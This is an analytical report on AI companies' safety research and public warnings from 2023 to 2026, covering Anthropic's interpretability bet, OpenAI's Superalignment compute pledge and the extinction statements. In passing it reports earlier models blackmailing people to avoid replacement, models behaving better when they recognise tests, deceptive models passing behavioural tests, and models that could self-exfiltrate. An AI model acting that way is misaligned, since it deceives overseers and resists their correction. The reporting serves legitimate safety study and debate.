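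Suppose, using invented numbers, that the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and that an advanced model would pass every behavioural test 95% of the time in either. Passing then gives the developers no evidence about which scenario they are in, and the chance of the pessimistic one stays at one half. Now suppose they can also inspect the model's internals with a method that detects half of all deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the method finds no deception, the chance of the pessimistic scenario falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. Even this imperfect method provides more evidence than any number of tests that a deceptive model would pass as often as an honest one.

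This is why Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It hoped that researchers might eventually audit a model the way programmers review code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there were none. It thought telling the two extreme scenarios apart was nearly impossible by other means but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. The bet was risky because researchers had understood only parts of vision models and small language models, and nothing close to a whole frontier model.

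### What became of the research bets

Interpretability is still central. Amodei has called understanding what models are thinking a task "of overriding importance". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he named it in September 2026 as one of four priorities for the extra time that slower progress would allow, although the methods remain limited. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a good reason to keep working on it. A more capable model can act more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

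His colleague Jan Leike described a practical use in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's researchers looked inside models to estimate how much the models' awareness of being tested made their results look better than they should. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found and removed a set of training data that had caused much of this awareness, and the finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved. This is useful, but much weaker than a code review that guarantees safety.

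Researchers are also still pursuing two other directions from 2023, both of which Hubinger listed among the work he considers essential. The first is testing for dangerous failure modes, in which researchers deliberately train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers now call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other convenient species used in biology. The second is understanding generalisation, or how training on one set of examples shapes behaviour in situations the examples didn't cover. One technique traces a model's answer back to the training data that most influenced it.

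Scalable oversight is still a priority but has made less progress. It aims to turn a small amount of careful human judgement into a large amount of supervision by having AI systems help check one another. In 2023 Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train systems beyond human ability. Leike reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, but had made little progress and didn't really know why.

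Process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve of instead of for getting results by whatever means work, seems to have faded. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. Neither Hubinger nor Leike mentions it in their essays. Others at Anthropic may still be pursuing it, but training has moved toward rewarding results. Of the routes to misalignment he described, Hubinger still worries most about large amounts of outcome-based training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, because such tasks reward a model for acquiring money and influence. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. In 2023 Anthropic had suggested that training models only on approved processes might be the simplest way to avoid many such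 problems.

The sixth direction, societal impacts, covered bias, misuse and the economic effects of AI. Anthropic continues this work in its published scenarios for the economy, which Amodei cited in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The most important addition is automated alignment research, which Anthropic had mentioned only in passing in 2023. Leike argued that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code. A reader replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike's plan has an advantage over aligning a superintelligence directly, because people can still follow what a human-level AI researcher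 does, but that alone doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

Anthropic's own specialists still disagree about how hard alignment will be. Leike was more optimistic than ever. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid replacement, but after fairly simple training such behaviour fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hubinger also thought current models were pretty well aligned, but he noted that the failures so far had been easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. Both agreed that the hard part begins when people can no longer understand what a model is doing. One would expect good results before that point in both an optimistic and a pessimistic world.

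In August 2026, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. The company based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The limitations it listed included sudden changes as models grow and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which are the two mechanisms that would make a pessimistic world look optimistic. A month later, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, in a post reproduced in Newsbeast's report on the warnings (2026).

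### From near the front to the front

Anthropic presented itself in 2023 as reluctant to speed up the field. It generally did not publish research that made AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the best public models had narrowed the gap.

Many readers on LessWrong gave the company credit for holding Claude back, since releasing it before ChatGPT would probably have brought money and attention. Others doubted that this had helped much. One thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about Claude. That was a guess, but an unreleased model can still start a race if rivals learn that it exists.

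Publishing only safety research doesn't fully solve the problem either. One reader noted that Stanford researchers had designed a more efficient type of language model partly by drawing on published interpretability work, some of it Anthropic's. RLHF also had both commercial and safety value. Anthropic replied that it didn't treat any field of research as automatically safe to publish and weighed each release individually.

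At the time, according to one commenter, an Anthropic employee had said the company aimed to stay near the front of the pack but not at the front. By 2026 Anthropic was making some of the strongest publicly available models, and Amodei was defending its place at the frontier as part of the strategy. That October, he replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, in a message that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei argued that the race to the top, his name for competition that pushes companies to copy one another's safety practices, was "hugely more effective" when the company leading it was at the frontier.

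Calvin had listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its chip design team, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call in September for a slower pace. They are hard to reconcile with a company that once withheld research because it did not want to speed up progress. But Anthropic never promised in the post to stay behind its rivals, and it warned against falling far behind them, which left it plenty of room to advance.

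Calvin also objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. The comment goes well beyond the 2023 post, which argued that safety research needs models near the frontier. Hardly any of the research in the post depends on being first.

Anthropic held back models again in 2026. It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners, for defending computer systems, until it made them generally available in June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic waited this time until it had better safeguards against hacking, whereas in 2022 it had waited partly to avoid showing the world a more capable system than it had seen. Many companies used the delay in 2026 to secure their systems.

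### Incentives and the missing stopping condition

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher known for his work on tools for learning, found the post "awfully unpersuasive". In his notes on it (2023), he objected mainly that Anthropic had not discussed incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees, and the company itself, would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that if Anthropic was claiming it would resist, it needed to explain how. He also asked why anyone should trust the company instead of calling for a complete halt to its work, and why other laboratories would pay attention to its published safety research.

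He also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Habryka thought Anthropic's plan was essentially to be the good guys, gain influence through capabilities research, and then behave better than everybody else. He wrote that the plan might work, but only if Anthropic's leaders deserved trust, and that he could judge their character only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had collapsed in November 2022, exposing a huge fraud.

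Some of Matuschak's other complaints have lost force. He thought Anthropic had ignored people who use AI to do harm, and the post does mention misuse mainly as a problem that would remain in the optimistic scenario. By 2026, Amodei was listing cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main dangers, and Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point for their own models. Matuschak also complained that the post didn't discuss relations with governments. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, explained on LessWrong that he had left the subject out to keep the post short. His team was briefing officials and pushing for better ways to measure AI safety, and whenever he showed Claude to officials, he made a point of breaking its safeguards.

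The objection about incentives has lasted better. When Olson made a similar argument in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Amodei answered Calvin by pointing to choices that had cost the company money, including the biological filters, the delay to Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Commercial pressure clearly hasn't decided everything, but most of Amodei's examples concern who may use a model, for what, and when, and few of them slowed the development of the next one. Anthropic's early restraint gave way on the pace of development, where Matuschak had predicted pressure to accelerate.

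Readers of the post also asked for a stopping condition. The commenter who wanted Anthropic to stop scaling complained that it planned to continue even in a pessimistic scenario, to sound the alarm, but had not said how the alarm would work or made any binding commitment. A world where the alarm comes in time might differ very little from one where it comes too late. The same commenter suspected that spreading belief evenly over the scenarios let Anthropic justify scaling against any objection by appealing to a different scenario.

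Another reader saw a problem that would arise even if everyone at Anthropic were honest. If several groups estimate how hard alignment is, each with some error, and decide independently whether to build, those that err toward optimism will go ahead. The most optimistic group then determines how fast everyone moves.

Anthropic replied that its first goal in a pessimistic world was to recognise that it was in one, which was difficult enough. It admitted that more of its research was then aimed at easier worlds, where it thought a given amount of work could do more to raise the chance of things going well, for instance from 20% to 30%. It also described early attempts to catch deception, such as looking for it in models that are not yet good at hiding it. These research plans are reasonable, but in them Anthropic doesn't specify what result would make it stop.

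In the post, Anthropic promised to commit, in ways outsiders could check, to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later, it set out these commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since removed the policy's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic would also stop if OpenAI and DeepMind shut down or agreed to slow down, or whether it saw itself in a race it had to win. In June 2026, Anthropic addressed the opposite case, in which it slows down and others don't. Olson reported that Anthropic wrote that slowing AI's self-improvement would be good, but that everyone could be less safe if this let "the least cautious actors" catch up. In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according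 to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026).

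## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 and the dispute over motives

On 30 May 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published its post, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman and Amodei both signed it. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

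David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction risk from AI had been a taboo subject, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. It then reached the companies, where some employees signed it.

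Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. That description doesn't fit Altman, who had blogged about the risk in 2015, but it may fit others. Hendrycks kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the exact danger, or about what to do, could all sign. He said a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

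### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The signatories from OpenAI included Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. At Google DeepMind, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed. At Anthropic, Amodei signed, along with his sister Daniela, the company's president, and at least four other co-founders. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed. The Center also lists two co-founders of xAI.

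The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that "Leaders from Meta have not signed". Yann LeCun, who then ran Meta's AI research, was among them. The Center does list two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. The hundreds of names that the Center displays first do not include Musk, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai or Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella.

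### What 22 words leave out

The sentence addresses only one of this report's five questions about each statement, the kind of harm, which it describes as "extinction." It gives no probability or date. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, signed it. Someone who put the chance at 1% could have signed just as honestly, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

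The statement also omits how AI might cause extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes two main routes: misuse or accidents, and misaligned AI. A government worried about pathogens might restrict who can use a model and who can order synthetic DNA, but these measures would do little about a model that nobody can switch off.

The sentence also gives no one a duty. A "global priority" belongs to the whole world, so a signer could start training a larger model the next day without breaking any promise. Wide agreement required this lack of commitment. Nate Soares, who had criticised Altman's February post, could sign the same text as Altman because it left out everything they disagreed about.

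The Center claimed somewhat more than its signers had. The headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is easy to read as a comparison of the two risks, although the signers had agreed only that both deserve priority. It also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Several hundred signatures can show that serious people hold an opinion, which was news in 2023, but not that the opinion is right.

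### Endorsing a danger and endorsing a restriction

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published a more specific request, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

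The institute used Altman's February post against his own company. It quoted his remark that outside review and limits on computing power might be important "at some point" and replied, "That point is now."

Few people at the leading laboratories signed the letter. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* named Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, among the early signers. When the letter had 1,125 signatures, The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI among the signers. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Amodei has since said that a pause made little sense in 2023.

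In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a shorter text and a larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction.

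The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI as endorsers, none of them in corporate leadership. It lists nobody at Meta or xAI, although the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, mentioned researchers from Meta. The only chief executive listed is Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

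A fourth text, from July 2026, goes further than a warning but does not call for a restriction. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

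| Text | What the signers endorsed | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4 | Musk and Mostaque; not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei |
| May 2023 | Extinction risk as a global priority | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; nobody from Meta's leadership |
| October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Zhang of Z.ai; nobody leading OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI |
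| July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the May statement, which required nothing of them, and declined to sign two others that would have restricted their work. This suggests that they fear the danger less than losing ground, though there are other reasons to refuse a pause. Hinton, who was as worried as anybody, didn't sign the March letter either. He told CNN that people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). He was at Google when the letter came out, which may have held him back, but he was no longer there when he gave CNN this explanation.

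The argument about rivals is weaker against the 2025 statement, which Hinton signed, because a prohibition would apply to competitors too, at least if governments could enforce it abroad. An executive might still object that "broad scientific consensus" could take decades, or that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. But several of these companies had made superintelligence their stated goal, and it would have been odd for their leaders to ask for a law against it. The 2026 text suggests they will accept a restriction that comes later, binds everyone and is enforced by someone else.

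### What Altman and Amodei told the Senate

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

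Altman spoke optimistically about jobs and asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised OpenAI's February post and was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Blumenthal gave Altman another chance, but Altman, who was under oath, still did not repeat his own words about extinction, which had been put to him at the hearing. He said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

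He spoke more openly about nearer harms. He said that one of his areas of greatest concern, with an election coming, was the ability of models to manipulate and persuade people. He also wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI.

Altman was specific about rules. In Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. SecurityWeek reported that the agency would also set safety standards and block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. That was as close as he came to describing a loss of control. Altman also said that OpenAI brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system,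 but the following week the company opposed making audits compulsory for models like its existing ones.

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July and sorted the dangers by when he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present. He thought there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI could supply the expertise most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. Altman had given the senators no such mechanism or timeframe. Amodei placed systems autonomous enough to threaten humanity further off. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chips to finished models, to set up testing and auditing for powerful new models, and to fund research into how to measure their dangers.

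### Warnings as advertising

Critics doubted the executives' motives from the start. They argued that the warnings advertise the companies' products, invite rules that suit the largest companies, and distract people from harm AI is already doing. Any of these charges, if true, would make an executive's signature weaker evidence of the danger, but would not show that the danger is imaginary.

Within days, the suspicion that the statement was advertising appeared in headlines, including the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Warning that AI could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which makes the companies selling it look impressive. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential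 to warning of its dangers, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages investment.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this growth. They preferred the simpler explanation that ChatGPT had prompted both the investment and the concern about extinction.

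The statement's history also counts against the charge. An academic proposed it, and most of those who signed had no AI product to sell. If warning of extinction were good advertising, Meta and Amazon, which were also selling AI, would probably have done it too. Executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. Altman was describing the danger before he had a company to promote. None of this rules out that executives sincerely believed the warning and also saw that it could be good publicity.

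### Rules that favour incumbents

The second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Economists are suspicious of licensing proposals like the one Altman made to the Senate because licences are a classic means of capture. Much of their cost is fixed. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million can't pay.

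Altman answered that the burden should fall on the few companies that could train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported. A capability threshold protects small firms that intend to stay small, but it does less for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which would eventually need a licence under standards that the incumbents had helped to write. Not all incumbents wanted licences, however. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

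Companies' responses to proposed laws are better evidence of their motives. In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" in themselves under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies. A year later Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53.

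This record fits poorly with the simple capture theory, since SB 1047 would have regulated the largest developers and spared start-ups, and most of the largest developers opposed it. But OpenAI's opposition is also hard to square with Altman's request to Congress for licensing, which would have been stricter than the bill. A company can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, but it can also find it convenient to support strict rules in the legislature least likely to pass them. Anthropic's support is somewhat better evidence of good faith because the law it backed could bind it, although it first asked for a weaker version.

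Warnings now also come from people who have no company to protect. In September 2026, the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on frontier AI described recent misbehaviour by AI agents as a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### The distraction argument

Bove reported in May 2023 that some experts thought chief executives were using existential risk to draw attention away from misinformation and bias. Hendrycks had tried to head off this complaint by writing in the press release that society must also deal with AI's present harms. It has since become perhaps the most common objection to talk of existential risk, usually made in opinion pieces and interviews. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as two premises so that it can be tested. They are not neutral, since one of them,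 Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters of March 2023 and October 2025.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
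2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Talk of existential risk would then distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment passes only the first test, as the ChatGPT explanation suggests, and more money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but executives in other industries were prominent in theirs too, because they have power and money. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But Altman's testimony doesn't fit this part of the premise, since he asked for a licensing agency.

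They found little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. That year whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would make little sense if talk of danger helped the company. The Gemini case is weak evidence, because a company will fix an embarrassing product whatever it tells legislators. The Senate hearing is better evidence, since Altman talked more readily there about jobs and elections than about extinction.

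Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These are only two governments, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that the UK's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk. They think this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming rather than local air pollution.

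So the first premise mostly fails as they state it. But they joined four effects with "and", so the premise is easy to refute. A critic needs only one of the four to be true and could drop the rest.

The second premise therefore matters more, but it is also doubtful. It assumes that attention is fixed, so that time spent discussing extinction reduces the time spent discussing bias. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about existential risk rose, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. This evidence is suggestive at best, since interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

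Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow that some distraction is possible. They give the example of a developer deciding whether to clean its training data, which is a sensible priority if bias is the main worry but would achieve very little on some accounts of existential risk.

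## OpenAI's changing tone, from mid-2023 to mid-2026

In May 2023 Altman described the danger of AI in three different ways within two weeks. On 16 May he told the Senat that his industry might do significant harm to the world. On 22 May OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk". On 30 May he signed the statement about extinction. He is very unlikely to have changed his mind twice that quickly, so audience and format must explain most of the difference, and a single mild or alarming document is poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. But the company's wording changed a good deal over the next three years, and in July 2023 it made a promise specific enough to compare with its conduct.

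### Two warnings in the summer of 2023

In "Governance of superintelligence", the three founders said it was conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Their severe warning was about systems OpenAI did not yet sell. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

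They gave two reasons for building superintelligence anyway. They believed it would lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be difficult and risky because the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying. They said a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

This fits badly with the founders' own proposal. They also suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, and that tracking computing power and energy use would help an authority enforce its rules. An authority that could enforce such a cap on every leading developer could use much the same records to enforce a complete halt. The founders might reply that a ban would give developers a stronger reason to cheat. They might also say that falling costs would eventually let groups too small to notice build superintelligence,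 but that would undermine a cap too.

Six weeks later, Leike and Sutskever gave a blunter warning in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and could arrive within the decade. They gave its benefits one sentence. They also admitted that OpenAI had no way of controlling such a system, because existing methods depend on people's ability to judge what a model does.

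Their technical solution was for OpenAI to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. To make sure this system was itself trustworthy, they would use other AI systems to help supervise it, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment. Leike, now at Anthropic, still defends a version of this plan.

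They gave themselves four years, until July 2027, and would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other specialists. If they failed, they hoped their findings would let OpenAI and everyone else "plan appropriately". They didn't say OpenAI would refrain from building superintelligence in that case.

The post was also a job advertisement aimed at machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, so Leike and Sutskever had a strong incentive to make the problem sound urgent. Still, OpenAI published the word "extinction" under its own name, where customers and investors could read it.

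### The Senate hears about measurement

By December 2023 OpenAI was using different language with legislators. Aleksander Mądry, who led its new Preparedness team, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI that repeatedly mentioned "catastrophic risk" but never extinction (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). He named four areas of concern: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models acting autonomously. He said his team would also look for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

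Mądry wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements". That is sensible for biological weapons, since researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make one. They can't run an equivalent test on a superintelligence, because none exists. A company that focuses on what it can measure will therefore tend to leave out the danger that most worried Leike and Sutskever, although work on model autonomy comes close to it.

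OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then still in draft, would define "catastrophic" risk to include existential risk, but the senators could not have learned that from the statement. The remedies in the statement were all OpenAI's own, such as tests, forecasts, internal thresholds and an advisory body of staff, whereas seven months earlier Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency.

### The promise of computing power

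The Superalignment announcement carried weight because OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and AI researchers can do little without it. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

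The pledge was narrower than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would acquire later. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and twice as much each year after that, it would have 1,500 units over four years (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). Setting aside 20 units every year would come to 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. Setting aside 20 units once, spread over the four years, would come to 1.3%.

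One source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team itself didn't know which of these OpenAI meant. It might even have meant a percent or two in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. It received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

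Kahn's sources were anonymous and may not have been neutral about a budget dispute they had lost. They had reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike gave the best corroboration, writing under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

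The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five sources are right, the boardroom fight kept OpenAI from meeting its pledge. The other account is worse for OpenAI because it suggests that nobody had set a budget to meet the pledge, even while its main sponsor was chief scientist.

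Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote, "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team, less than eleven months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorously testing models under development much more than working out in advance how to control far stronger ones. Mądry had done the same in December. So by the spring of 2024, the way OpenAI organised its research had changed in the same direction as its language.

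OpenAI presented the end of the team as a merger with its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate group can, but they may also find it harder to refuse when a product team needs their time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose enthusiasm for an idealistic team, underfund it, and then dissolve it while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

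### OpenAI's answer to the senators

That July, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if so, how, or if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead (US Senate, 2024). Their paraphrase made the pledge larger, because it dropped the words "secured to date", and looser, because AI safety covers much more than aligning superintelligence.

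Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He said the commitment had always covered safety work throughout OpenAI and had never been to a single team. Altman also wrote that at least 20% would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported.

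The announcement gives OpenAI some support. Leike and Sutskever had called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" but had also written that they expected many teams to contribute. On a strict reading, OpenAI promised the computing power for work on a problem rather than to the team, and critics were wrong to treat it as the team's.

But the pledge was about superintelligence alignment, and the same post described work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as separate from the new effort. If OpenAI can count training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, it can meet the pledge without devoting any computing power to superintelligence alignment. The wording about many teams also doesn't explain why the main team was so short of chips.

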